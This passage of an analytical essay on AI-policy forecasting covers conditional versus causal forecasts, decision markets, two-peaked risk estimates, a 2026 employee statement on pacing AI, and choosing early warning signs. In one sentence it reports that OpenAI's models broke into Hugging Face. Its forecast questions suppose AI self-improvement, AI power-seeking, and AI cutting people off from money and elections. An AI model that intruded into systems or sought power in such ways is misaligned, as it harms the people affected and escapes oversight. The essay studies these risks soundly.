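The blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, compares conditional bets to observational studies in medicine. A later post, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, gives the example of vitamin D. People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all. The post's policy example is a no-fly zone over Ukraine. If an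 American president declared one, forecasters should raise their estimate of the risk of nuclear war, partly because shooting down Russian aircraft is dangerous and partly because they would have learned that the president was inclined to take risks.

The error can also make a policy look better than it is. If careful governments are more likely to order a halt, and also to inspect laboratories and fund safety research, the futures with a halt will look good partly because of those governments' other actions. Someone who sees only the two conditional forecasts can't tell the size or direction of the error.

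### Asking a question that isolates the decision

A forecaster can remove much of the error by conditioning on what the government knows when it decides. Suppose the government orders a halt whenever a model fails a safety test, and the 80% and 20% arise because 80% of hard-to-control models and 20% of the others fail it. If the government publishes the test result, the forecaster can ask about the halt separately for each result.

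| Test result | Chance that the models are hard to control | Risk with a halt | Risk without a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 63% | 15.9% | 20.4% |
| Pass | 10% | 4.1% | 6.5% |

The misleading comparison was between the 15.9% in the first row and the 6.5% in the second. Within each row, the halt lowers the risk, as expected.

This works only if the forecaster knows roughly what the government knows. Governments also act on secret intelligence, private warnings from companies and a president's temper, so the decision itself can reveal information the forecaster lacks. The method also makes half of the forecasts in this example impossible to check. If the government always orders a halt after a failed test, nobody will observe the future with a 20.4% risk.

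Forecasters should also avoid conditioning on events that happen after the decision. For example, preventing accidents is one of the ways a halt might work. If forecasters compared futures with and without a halt, but only those with no serious accident during 2028, they would leave out part of the halt's benefit.

Another approach is to ask directly about an imposed change, for example, "Suppose the president draws lots on 1 June to decide whether to order the halt. How likely is a catastrophe if the halt is drawn, and how likely if it isn't?" The result of a lottery isn't evidence about the models, so the right answers are 8.6% with the halt and 11.8% without it.

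Nobody will be able to score those answers, because presidents don't make such decisions by lottery. Respondents may also slip back into imagining the circumstances in which a halt would normally happen. Companies might resist a halt chosen by lottery more than one ordered after a frightening test, because the lottery halt would have no public alarm behind it. If a president would order a halt only after a public scare, the forecaster should include the scare in the question and compare ordering a halt after it with not ordering one.

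Neither approach requires people to agree about the overall danger. In the halt example, a pessimist who thinks there is a 60% chance that models are hard to control would put the risk at 19.6% without a halt and 15.2% with one. She would agree with the original forecaster about the halt's effect in each case, and both would favour it. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, an essay on how forecasters could help with AI risk, makes a similar point about conditional forecasts in general and suggests announcing in advance which decisions a forecast will inform.

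### Decision markets

Some economists and computer scientists would rather have people bet on the effects of a policy. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay, say, £1 if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. A decision market, an idea from the economist Robin Hanson, has one such market for each option. The decision maker picks the option with the best forecast, and traders in the other markets get their money back. Hanson calls government by this method futarchy.

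Betting doesn't turn conditional forecasts into causal ones. If traders held the beliefs in the halt example, a contract paying £1 in a catastrophe would cost about 16p in the market conditional on a halt and 6.5p in the market conditional on no halt. Hanson accepts that the two kinds of estimate can differ, and *Decision Selection Bias* gives the example of a company deciding whether to dump its chief executive. His reply to Dynomight, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, repeats remedies he first published in 2006. He proposes allowing people with access to the decision maker's information to trade, and having the decision maker announce the timing of the decision just beforehand, so that traders needn't fear a choice based on later news.

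Those remedies amount to conditioning on what the government knows, and they have the same limits. If officials who had seen the failed test could trade on it, the price for no halt would rise to about 20p, above the 16p for a halt, and the prices would point to the right decision. But a government would probably be reluctant to let officials trade on secret test results.

Dynomight argues that letting the market make the choice wouldn't fix the problem either, and gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and a trader thinks there is a 59% chance that it's heads. When the market closes, somebody flips the coin with the more expensive contract, and people who bet on the other coin get refunds. The trader should pay more for coin B's contract, although she thinks coin B is less likely to land heads. If other traders discover that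 it always lands heads, the contract's price will rise and she will win. If they discover that it always lands tails, the price will fall and she will get her money back.

A high-variance policy resembles coin B. A treaty that will either work or fail completely could trade above a more predictable law with a slightly better chance of success, because traders expect a refund if the treaty starts to look bad. One commenter objected that a trader has no incentive to overpay once her own bid might cause the flip, since she could then be stuck with a poor bet. If so, the market may still pick the best option but give misleading estimates for the others. The objection is plausible but informal, and a government that wanted accurate estimates as well as the ranking would still have a problem.

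Randomizing some decisions removes this confusion. Hanson has suggested that a futarchy should randomly reject perhaps 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept. A reader asked whether traders would then have to bet only on the random cases, and the halt example suggests that they would. If the government randomly cancelled 5% of its halts, 190 futures would join the 6,200 already in the group without a halt, raising that group's risk only from 6.5% to 6.9%. Among the 190 cancelled halts, however, the risk would be 20.4%, compared with 15.9% where the halt went ahead. A market limited to halts that the government had already chosen would therefore reveal the benefit of halting.

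Decision markets also need randomness to encourage honest trading. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager choosing between two software developers. The markets give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the expert corrects only A's figure, the manager will still hire B, and the expert will earn nothing because nobody will see how A would have done. If she also dishonestly pushes B's figure below 70%, the manager will hire A, and the expert can expect to profit from her correction.

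Othman and Sandholm had proved that no payment rule can always reward honesty in such a market if the decision maker simply takes the option with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues extended the result by showing that a rule can do so only if every option has some chance of being selected. Suppose one option has no chance, and two experts disagree only about that option. Nobody will ever check their forecasts for it, so no payment can give both of them a reason to report their true beliefs.

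If every option has some chance of being chosen, the market can divide each reward by the probability of the chosen option. A correct forecast about an option with a 5% chance would then pay 20 times the normal amount, but only a twentieth of the time. On average, the expert would earn the same as for any other option, so she would have no reason to steer the choice.

This is expensive. If the normal reward could reach £50,000 and the market has a budget of £1 million, each option needs at least a 5% chance of selection. A smaller chance would require a larger budget. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the experts' rewards also become highly variable.

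The bigger problem is that the decision maker will sometimes have to choose an option that looks worse. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager's promise to do this wouldn't be believable. A government's promise would be even less believable. In the halt example, halting lowers the risk of catastrophe by 3.2 percentage points, so a 5% chance of randomly forgoing the halt adds 0.16 points to that risk. If a catastrophe kills at least 800 million people, that is an average of at least 1.3 million or so deaths, which no minister could defend as a way to get honest forecasts from a market.

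The guarantee of honesty also holds only for experts who consider one forecast at a time and don't otherwise care which option wins. An expert who plans to trade again could mislead the others now and profit later. An AI company that stood to lose billions from a halt might be willing to lose a few million in the market to prevent one.

These markets seem better suited to small, repeated decisions with quick results. For example, a regulator could randomly choose which AI companies to inspect each quarter and let people bet on how many safety failures each company reports. This would help measure the effect of inspections, though not of the law that created the regulator.

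### What two policy exercises measured

The 2023 Metaculus workshop lasted two days and included around 20 professional forecasters and subject experts. On average, five or six forecasters answered each question in the report, and the published figures are medians. For most questions, they estimated either how likely a policy was with and without some earlier event, or how likely a dangerous development was with and without a policy in place. The numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but people still commonly ask policy questions in this form.

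Restricting models' access to their own programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which software sends requests to a model, appeared to have the largest effect of any single policy. Participants gave a 90% chance that agents built on language models would recursively improve the software around them if there were no such restrictions, and 67% if there were. Metaculus concluded that people worried about self-improvement could have a large impact by making a restriction more likely.

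That conclusion treats a difference between conditional forecasts as a causal effect, which other results from the workshop give reasons to doubt. Participants put the chance of US limits on computing power by 2025 at 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and at 10% if it didn't. They repeatedly said that a warning shot would make governments act. If a warning shot would also prompt API restrictions, governments would mostly adopt them in futures where AI already looked dangerous, and the 23-point difference could understate their effect. The difference could instead overstate the effect if careful governments would adopt the restrictions alongside other measures.

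The forecasts show some sign of the second problem. Participants gave a 7% chance of API restrictions by 2027, and a 5% chance of API restrictions together with export controls, which would ban Americans from releasing powerful models openly. So about five-sevenths of the futures with API restrictions also had export controls. Participants put the chance of self-improvement at 60% with both policies, and at 67% with API restrictions, with or without export controls. For these figures to be consistent, the chance with API restrictions alone would have to be about 85%, only slightly below the 90% with no restrictions. Medians from five or six people may not be consistent, so the 85% is only suggestive. But a legislator who read the 67% as the result of API restrictions alone could have badly overestimated their effect.

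The workshop also estimated the chance of self-improvement, not the chance of catastrophe. Someone who thinks self-improvement is usually harmless could accept every estimate and still see little reason to restrict it.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts, asked about harm directly. It was a Delphi study, so participants saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons before revising their own, and 214 completed all three rounds. They rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, under two scenarios.

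"Business as usual" means that organisations and governments continue existing practices and add no further AI-specific measures. "Pragmatic mitigations" means that they make practical, cost-effective efforts to address the risks. The experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was lower under pragmatic mitigations than under business as usual, falling from 21.5% to 12% for AI with dangerous capabilities, from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 16.6% to about 7% for competition between developers. The number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to 5, though all 24 stayed at 5% or above.

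This design comes closer to a causal question, because the experts rated the same risks under both suppositions and weren't asked to guess when governments would act. But the study left the policies vague. The researchers kept the description short to avoid anchoring the experts on figures such as a share of national income, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different packages. They also didn't ask which measures would work. One expert may have had mandatory safety tests in mind and another an international treaty, so the 9.5-point fall for dangerous capabilities is an average over unspecified policies.

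The alternative in the Delphi figures, a world in which no one adopts new AI safety measures, is also unrealistic. Companies and governments will probably adopt some before 2030 whether or not any particular law passes, so using the figures to argue for a law would probably exaggerate what that law could add.

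## Stating an expectation with two peaks

Suppose a legislature is about to vote on a law that would require a licence to train the most powerful AI models. A forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2035 at 12% if the law fails. If it passes, she sees a 50% chance that other countries adopt matching rules, so that the requirement applies worldwide and the risk falls to 4%. She sees an equal chance that the law instead moves development to less careful builders in places it doesn't cover, raising the risk to 22%. These hypothetical numbers are her estimates of the law's own effect, after allowing for legislatures' tendency to pass such laws when AI looks dangerous.

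Her overall risk estimate with the law is 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 22% = 13%, one point higher than without it. If a legislator asks what the law would do and she answers "it's about neutral", she reports the average correctly but leaves out that she expects the law either to lower the risk by 8 points or to raise it by 10. A colleague who thinks the law is mostly paperwork, and will add one point of risk however other countries respond, could give the same answer.

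The 13% is enough for anyone who only wants to know the chance of catastrophe if the law passes. The 4% and the 22% are the forecasts she expects to give once she knows how other countries and companies have responded. By stating them, she tells the legislator that her estimate will probably change a lot within a few years, and what would change it. Her colleague also estimates 13% but doesn't expect that number to change.

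### Scenario weights, quantiles and chips

The simplest way to write down her belief is as two scenarios, each with a weight and a forecast, which is how she first described it. Statisticians call this a mixture. Readers can check the arithmetic, and those who disagree can say whether they dispute the weights or the forecasts.

A forecaster who uses scenarios can easily leave out the middle case. For example, the law might bind only in America, Europe and a few allied countries, which would leave the risk at about 12%. Here is how the forecast changes as she gives that case more weight.

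| Binds worldwide (4%) | Binds in some countries (12%) | Moves to less careful builders (22%) | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 13.0% |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 12.8% |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 12.4% |

The average hardly moves, but the forecast in the last row has its highest peak in the middle. Two neat scenarios are easier to think of than a muddled one in between, so a forecaster who has written down only two should ask how likely the muddled one is. She should also give a range within each scenario, since she can't know that the risk under a worldwide law would be exactly 4%. She might put that risk at 2% to 6%, and the risk in the bad case at 17% to 27%.

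Many surveys ask for quantiles instead. The forecaster thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below the 25th percentile and a 50% chance of falling below the 50th, or median. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of methods for clinical trials, notes that quantiles are clearly defined, which helps the person running the exercise guide an expert through it.

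Three quantiles can hide two peaks. The licensing forecaster's 25th percentile is 4% and her 75th is 22%. Half of her probability lies below 6% and half above 17%, so her median could be any number in between. If she gives it as 12%, readers will probably imagine a single hump around 12%, where she thinks the risk almost certainly won't be. She would do better to give her 10th, 40th, 60th and 90th percentiles, which are about 3%, 5%, 19% and 25%, because the jump from 5% to 19% shows the gap.

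Asking for quantiles can also create peaks that nobody believes in. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) describes a pilot in which experts gave their medians and quartiles for a drug's effect. Some misunderstood the terms, and their answers produced U-shaped curves that, on review, looked nothing like their beliefs. For example, a doctor who expects a drug to help about half of patients might give 10% and 90% as the lowest and highest plausible figures. Anyone who reads those as quartiles will conclude that she sees a 50% chance that the true figure is below 10% or above 90%.

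Partly for this reason, the drug developers came to prefer chips and bins, also called the roulette method, which *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) credits to Gore in 1987. The facilitator divides the possible values into bins and hands the expert some chips. With 20 chips, each represents 5%, so an expert who puts five in one bin gives it a 25% chance. Experts seem to find this more intuitive, although the one formal test the review describes had only 12 subjects.

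The licensing forecaster's chips show two heaps, as long as the facilitator chooses narrow bins.

| Width of each bin | Chips in each bin, from 0% risk up to 30% |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 8, 2, 0, 3, 5, 2 |
| 10 points | 10, 3, 7 |
| 15 points | 10, 10 |

With the widest bins, the same belief looks completely flat. Twenty chips are also too coarse for rare events, because each chip is worth 5%. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that the law provokes a conflict and pushes the risk to 60%, she has to either ignore that chance or overstate it by giving it a whole chip.

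Analysts often replace the heaps with a smooth curve, which can undo the benefit of using them. *Incorporating genuine prior information about between-study heterogeneity* (2017) suggests fitting a gamma or lognormal curve. That is sensible for its subject, how much the results of medical trials differ from one another. But both curves have only one peak, so fitting either to the licensing forecast would put a lot of probability between 10% and 15%, where the forecaster put no chips. She should ask the analyst to keep the original heaps.

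For a policy, the most useful statement of a forecast with two peaks is probably a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a range of risk: a 50% chance of a worldwide law, with a risk of 2–6%, and a 50% chance of displaced development, with a risk of 17–27%. The list shows why there are two peaks, which chips and quantiles do not. Chips are still a good way to check the list. If the forecaster places them without thinking about her scenarios and several land between the two peaks, she has probably left a scenario out.

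### Outcomes, doubts and camps

People use "bimodal" for three different situations, and a chart can look the same in all of them.

Sometimes the outcomes themselves are mostly very good or very bad. A surgeon may know that an operation cures 70% of patients and kills the other 30%. She has no doubts about how the operation works, and she can't predict which result a given patient will get by reading more studies.

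A forecaster may be torn between two accounts of the world. An expert on the LEAP forecasting panel wrote that their forecasts reflected "the ambivalence I feel between competing narratives". One narrative is that AI is overhyped and developers will run out of good data, and the other is that people are deluding themselves that only living things can be intelligent. The forecast can have two peaks even if neither narrative ends in triumph or disaster. The licensing forecaster has this kind of doubt. She is unsure how governments and companies respond to such laws, and she could learn more before the vote.

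Two peaks can also appear when a group has split into confident camps. If 50 advisers are sure that the licensing law would bring the risk to 4% and another 50 are sure it would be 22%, a chart of their combined views has the same two peaks as the forecaster's. The average is again 13%, but none of the 100 advisers believes it. A legislator who meets such a group should find out why the camps disagree, because at least one of them is badly wrong. The February 2026 survey of safety leaders shows a split of this kind, with a second cluster of answers at 50% or more, but it doesn't show that any one respondent had a two-peaked forecast.

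Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, measured how much of the spread in LEAP's forecasts comes from doubt and how much from disagreement. They combined the experts' individual forecasts into one pooled distribution and divided up its variance with a standard formula:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts

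In the licensing example, both possible risks lie 9 points from the average of 13%, so the variance is 9² = 81. If 100 people all share the forecaster's doubts, all of this variance is within each person's forecast, whereas with the two camps of 50 it is all between the camps.

Across all the questions on which LEAP's experts could express uncertainty, doubt within individual experts accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between experts for 51%. So someone who consults a single expert will on average hear only about half of the spread, even if that expert is frank about her doubts. Among members of the public, doubt accounted for 37%, which suggests that they were more confident relative to how much they disagreed.

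The shares vary by question. When experts forecast how much American work generative AI would assist, the experts' own doubt made up 65% of the variation for 2025 but 53% for 2030. They were less sure of themselves about 2030, and they also disagreed more. In their written reasons, one expert saw "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", while another called the rapid-progress scenario "unhinged".

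These figures measure width and can't show how many peaks there are. Most of the questions asked for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's answers, which they acknowledge required assumptions about the curve's shape. The curve fitted to the ambivalent expert's answers could therefore have had one broad peak. The questions were also about topics such as electricity use and mathematics, and the balance between doubt and disagreement may be different for questions about catastrophe.

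### Mixed expectations in "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, and more than 1,200 signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

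The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied all 70 signatories' comments that were public that day, along with a list of 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Danny Sawyer, a senior research scientist at Google, wrote that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and "could do more harm than good if done without proper care". He signed because he would rather any attempt be researched and planned than improvised in a crisis. Dawn Song of Meta similarly warned about a badly designed scheme, and worried about arbitrary thresholds that would hold back innovation without tracking the real risk.

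Signing was consistent with these doubts. Suppose the licensing forecaster expects a year of preparation to raise the chance of a worldwide law from 50% to 70%. The risk with the law would then be 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 22% = 9.4%, below the 12% without it. She could think the law slightly harmful if passed today and still support the preparation. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi describes holding roughly this position until OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. He had opposed forcing companies to slow down, partly because the available tools were poor, but had supported preparing for a slowdown.

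Preparation could also backfire. Governments may be more likely to use a brake once they have one, and preparation adds to the risk if it makes a law more likely to pass but no more likely to work. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, wrote that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI in a few hands, though he concluded that this was a reason to start work on better proposals early. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI argued that if rules cover only public models, the most advanced work may move into private systems beyond independent scrutiny, which is close to the bad half of the licensing example.

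Other commenters described different expectations. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that highly capable AI can go "very well or very badly for humanity", which is a view of the technology rather than of any attempt to slow it. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely but took the chance of catastrophe seriously, so his forecast may have one large peak and one small one. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown, and also worried that the world wouldn't negotiate one in time. Luke Bennett of Anthropic saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down", so his forecast for the policy apparently had no bad peak.

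The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories don't agree with one another. None of the comments quoted here includes a probability, so we can't tell whether Sawyer gave the harmful case 10% or 60%. People who expected even the preparation to do harm presumably didn't sign, so the comments are poor evidence of how common each view is inside the companies.

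### Is the future two-peaked at all?

One argument for two peaks is that superintelligence, once built, will either share enough of our aims for the future to go extremely well, or it won't and we will lose nearly everything. On this view, the gap in value between success and failure is so large that differences within each hardly matter.

If that is right, the best option is always the one with the highest chance of success, however good success is or bad failure is. If G is the value of success, B the value of failure and p the chance of success, an option's expected value is B + p(G − B), which rises with p because G is greater than B. For example, a research project might have a 1% chance of building a safe superintelligence, a 1% chance of building a dangerous one and a 98% chance of building nothing. It is worth backing only if whoever would otherwise build superintelligence has less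 than a 50% chance of doing so safely.

The simplification assumes that no futures fall between the two peaks. But people might survive under a permanent dictatorship, or lose control of the future but live comfortably, and some of the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 thought that disempowerment might not be bad. If such futures are likely, we can't rank policies by their chance of "success" alone, because a policy can also do good by turning a bad future into a mediocre one.

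The blogger Lovre argues against two peaks in *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction*. He expects the future to look more like the present, as a compromise between many parties. He thinks AI will probably improve gradually, so weaker systems will have changed the world, and on balance made it more resilient, before any system could overpower humanity. He also expects AI's abilities to stay uneven, with superhuman mathematicians that aren't superhuman at everything else, and he thinks people will find it easier to trade with AIs than many suppose. These are all reasons for a smaller peak at the bottom. He expects a smaller peak at the top because humanity probably won't use AI to pursue the most ambitious moral goals, even if AI turns out to be fairly easy to align.

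Lovre's reasons are plausible, but he only sketches his distribution, without numbers. Gradual progress doesn't guarantee a middling result, since people could slowly lose all their power. Extinction also makes a peak by itself, because anyone who gives it a 10% chance has put 10% of their forecast on a single point at the bottom of the scale, however smoothly they spread the rest. So Lovre's case seems stronger against the peak at the top than against the one at the bottom. If they placed chips, many people who call the future bimodal might find one tall heap at extinction and the other chips scattered widely.

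In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry to an essay contest run by the grant-maker Future Fund, Alex Bates argues that the spread of risk around a central estimate matters at least as much as the estimate. He surveyed 42 people about six steps that would all have to happen for an out-of-control AI to cause a catastrophe, such as safe systems proving much harder to build than unsafe ones. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. He then simulated 5,000 worlds by picking one respondent's answer at random for each step. The risk was below 3% in about half of those worlds and 50% or more in about 5% of them.

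Multiplying the probabilities produces the low results. If four steps each have a 60% chance and a fifth has 10%, the product is about 1.3%, and even a sixth step with a 100% chance can't raise it. One low answer therefore affects the product far more than one high answer.

Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the simulated risks (the 5,000 values multiplied together, then the 5,000th root taken), not the chance of a catastrophe. For the licensing law, the geometric mean of 4% and 22% is about 9.4%, which would make the law look clearly beneficial. But if the law passed in 200 separate worlds and worked in 100 of them, we should expect 4 catastrophes in those worlds and 22 in the others, or a catastrophe in 13% of worlds overall. Bates acknowledges that the simple average of his simulated risks is much higher than 1.6%, and close to the Future Fund's estimate of 15%.

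His simulation also treats disagreement between people as uncertainty about the world. It can combine an optimist's answer on one step with a pessimist's on the next, although people who are pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about the others. The survey accepted only single numbers, and some respondents told him they couldn't answer accurately because their real beliefs were more complicated, in some cases with two peaks. The distribution he found appears to have one large peak near zero and a long tail, rather than two peaks.

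His broader claim about the spread holds up better than the 1.6%. If half of the possible worlds contribute almost nothing to the average risk, the risk in the other half must average about twice the overall figure. A researcher who accepted his model and then learned that she wasn't in a low-risk world would have to roughly double her estimate, and she couldn't have worked that out from the average alone.

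## Choosing early signs that tell the two outcomes apart

The forecaster in the licensing example thinks the law is equally likely to bind worldwide or to move development to less careful builders. She wants to know which well before 2035. An early sign is an event, due soon, that is more likely under one scenario than the other. She chooses to watch for an agreement between her government and its main rival in AI, signed within a year of the vote, that lets each verify what the other is training.

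She puts the chance of an agreement at 70% if the law binds, because a rival with matching rules will want to check that everyone else follows them. If the law displaces development, she puts it at 20%, because a rival that is gaining business has little reason to let inspectors in.

### Updating on the verification agreement

| Scenario | Credence now | Chance of an agreement | Agreement in this scenario | No agreement in this scenario |
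|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law binds worldwide | 50% | 70% | 35% | 15% |
| Law displaces development | 50% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Total | 100% | | 45% | 55% |

Bayes' rule gives her new credence once she knows whether the agreement came. She takes the probability of the scenario and the news together, and divides it by the total probability of the news. If the two governments sign:

- P(binds | agreement) = (0.70 × 0.50) / 0.45 = 78%
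- Risk of catastrophe = 0.78 × 4% + 0.22 × 22% = 8%

If the year ends without an agreement:

- P(binds | no agreement) = (0.30 × 0.50) / 0.55 = 27%
- Risk of catastrophe = 0.27 × 4% + 0.73 × 22% = 17.1%

The risk without the law is 12%, so an agreement would suggest that the law lowers the risk, and the lack of one would suggest that the law raises it. Her two possible future estimates must also average to her present one: 0.45 × 8% + 0.55 × 17.1% = 13%. If they averaged 11%, she would expect to become more optimistic, and she should lower her estimate now.

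This calculation assumes that the agreement matters only as evidence about which scenario she is in. If inspections would themselves make AI safer, the risk after an agreement would be lower than 8%. The result also depends heavily on the 20% figure. If she raised it to 40% because she thought a rival might well sign for show, an agreement would raise her credence only to 64%, and the risk would be 10.5%.

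A sign is useless if it has the same probability in both scenarios. AI companies will almost certainly complain about the law whether or not it binds, so their complaints shouldn't move her from 50%. A useful sign also has to appear while somebody can still act on it, and people who disagree about the law have to agree on whether the sign has appeared. "Verification agreement" is too vague for that, so she should say in advance whether a signature is enough or whether inspectors must have visited a data centre.

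### Value of information

Suppose she considers a more dramatic sign, that the rival shuts down its largest data centre within the year. She gives this a 7% chance if the law binds and 2% if it doesn't. The ratio of these chances is the same as for the agreement, so the shutdown would also take the risk to 8%. But there is only a 4.5% chance that it happens, so she would probably watch for a year without seeing it, and her estimate would then move only from 13% to 13.2%.

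Forecasters can compare such signs by their value of information, which is how much the answer would change an estimate on average. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, use this formula, in which p is the risk now and q is the risk after the news:

- Size of a change: D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))
- Value of information = P(sign) × D(risk if it happens, risk now) + P(no sign) × D(risk if it doesn't, risk now)

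D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the estimate stays the same. McCaslin and colleagues then divide the result by its largest possible value, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. This gives the share of a person's uncertainty that the person expects the sign to remove.

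The verification agreement scores 2.4% and the data centre shutdown 0.15%. Even knowing for certain which scenario she was in would score only 10%, because the forecaster would learn whether the risk of catastrophe was 4% or 22%, not whether one was coming. The agreement gives her about a quarter of that information. It removes about 19% of her uncertainty about the narrower question of whether the law binds. Low scores are therefore normal for signs of a distant and fairly unlikely event, and a sign can be much better at showing whether a policy is working than at predicting a catastrophe.

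### Conditional trees

The licensing forecaster thought of her own sign. To get better signs from experts, McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Of these, 21 were experts on AI or existential risk and three were superforecasters. Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They then thought of events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would change that estimate a lot, and picked the best one. They usually did the same for two later dates, often 2050 and 2070, assuming the earlier event had happened. The result is a conditional tree, a branching diagram with a probability on each branch.

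A team that included the interviewers turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions specific enough to settle. One expert had suggested a "warning shot" in which AI takes away many people's control over an important part of their lives. The team's version lists several events that would count, such as AI systems in one country freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year, or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

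Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the chance of extinction below 1%, spent about a minute on each question so that the researchers could drop the weaker ones. They later gave more careful forecasts on 13 of the new questions and ten popular ones from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. For each, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. One of the platform questions was among the highest scoring.

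| Event | Deadline | Average share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people, which nobody intended, and experts think the response has not reduced the risk | 2050 | 6.3% |
| AI shuts many people out of their money, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% |
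| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it has sought power | 2050 | 1.6% |
| Experts think an extinction-level pathogen is possible and will be fairly cheap to make | 2030 | 1.4% |
| Best platform question: OpenAI announces that it has solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence | 2027 | 0.3% |

Nine of the 13 new questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.025). Among questions due later, they were on average eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

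The comparison is biased toward the new questions because the same eight people had helped to screen them, so many of those that remained were ones they already found informative. The researchers chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity. People also like forecasting things that are interesting in themselves. Questions about AI making films and language models playing chess, for example, were popular but scored zero. The study is decent evidence that popularity is a poor guide to usefulness, but weaker evidence that a team needs two dozen interviews to do better.

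Some of the high scores also depend on one person. One superforecaster gave only a 0.5% chance that AI would shut people out of their money and elections, but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it did. The event scored 25% for that person, and leaving them out lowers its average score from 3.6% to about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues argue that an outlier in such a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. They may be right, but a ranking that depends on one answer is not a safe guide to which events to watch.

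Eleven experts who were more worried about AI each rated a random subset of the questions, and four to six of them answered each question. They gave their highest score, 14.7%, to the question of whether there would still be no aligned AGI by 2070. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. If there was no aligned AGI by then, the experts would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction, while the superforecasters would on average lower theirs, perhaps because they would conclude that nobody had built AGI of any kind. The same sign could therefore move the two groups' estimates further apart.

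The experts also expected to learn much more from later events. Their questions for 2050 and 2070 scored 5.9% on average, compared with 0.63% for those due by 2030. The superforecasters' averages were nearly the same for both periods.

Several signs together can change a forecast much more than one. Seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of four high-scoring events. If all four happened, their average estimate of extinction risk would be 10.7 times as high as before, and if none did, it would be 0.3 times as high.

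All these scores rely on conditional forecasts, which many of the forecasters at first struggled to make consistent. Someone who puts extinction at 1% can't also say that an event has a 20% chance and would raise the risk to 10%, because 20% of 10% is already 2%. Anyone choosing early signs should first check forecasts for this inconsistency, since a forecaster who makes this mistake will tend to exaggerate how much a sign matters.

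### Eight weeks of argument

If people disagree about AI because they expect different things in the next few years, early signs should bring their views closer. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The participants were eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and eleven people concerned about AI risk (AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well).

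Over eight weeks, sceptics and concerned participants debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants met online and on video calls, summarised one another's views, and looked for possible events by 2030 that would change somebody's mind.

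| | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The debate didn't cause all of this small convergence. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's main arguments well. However, one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right.

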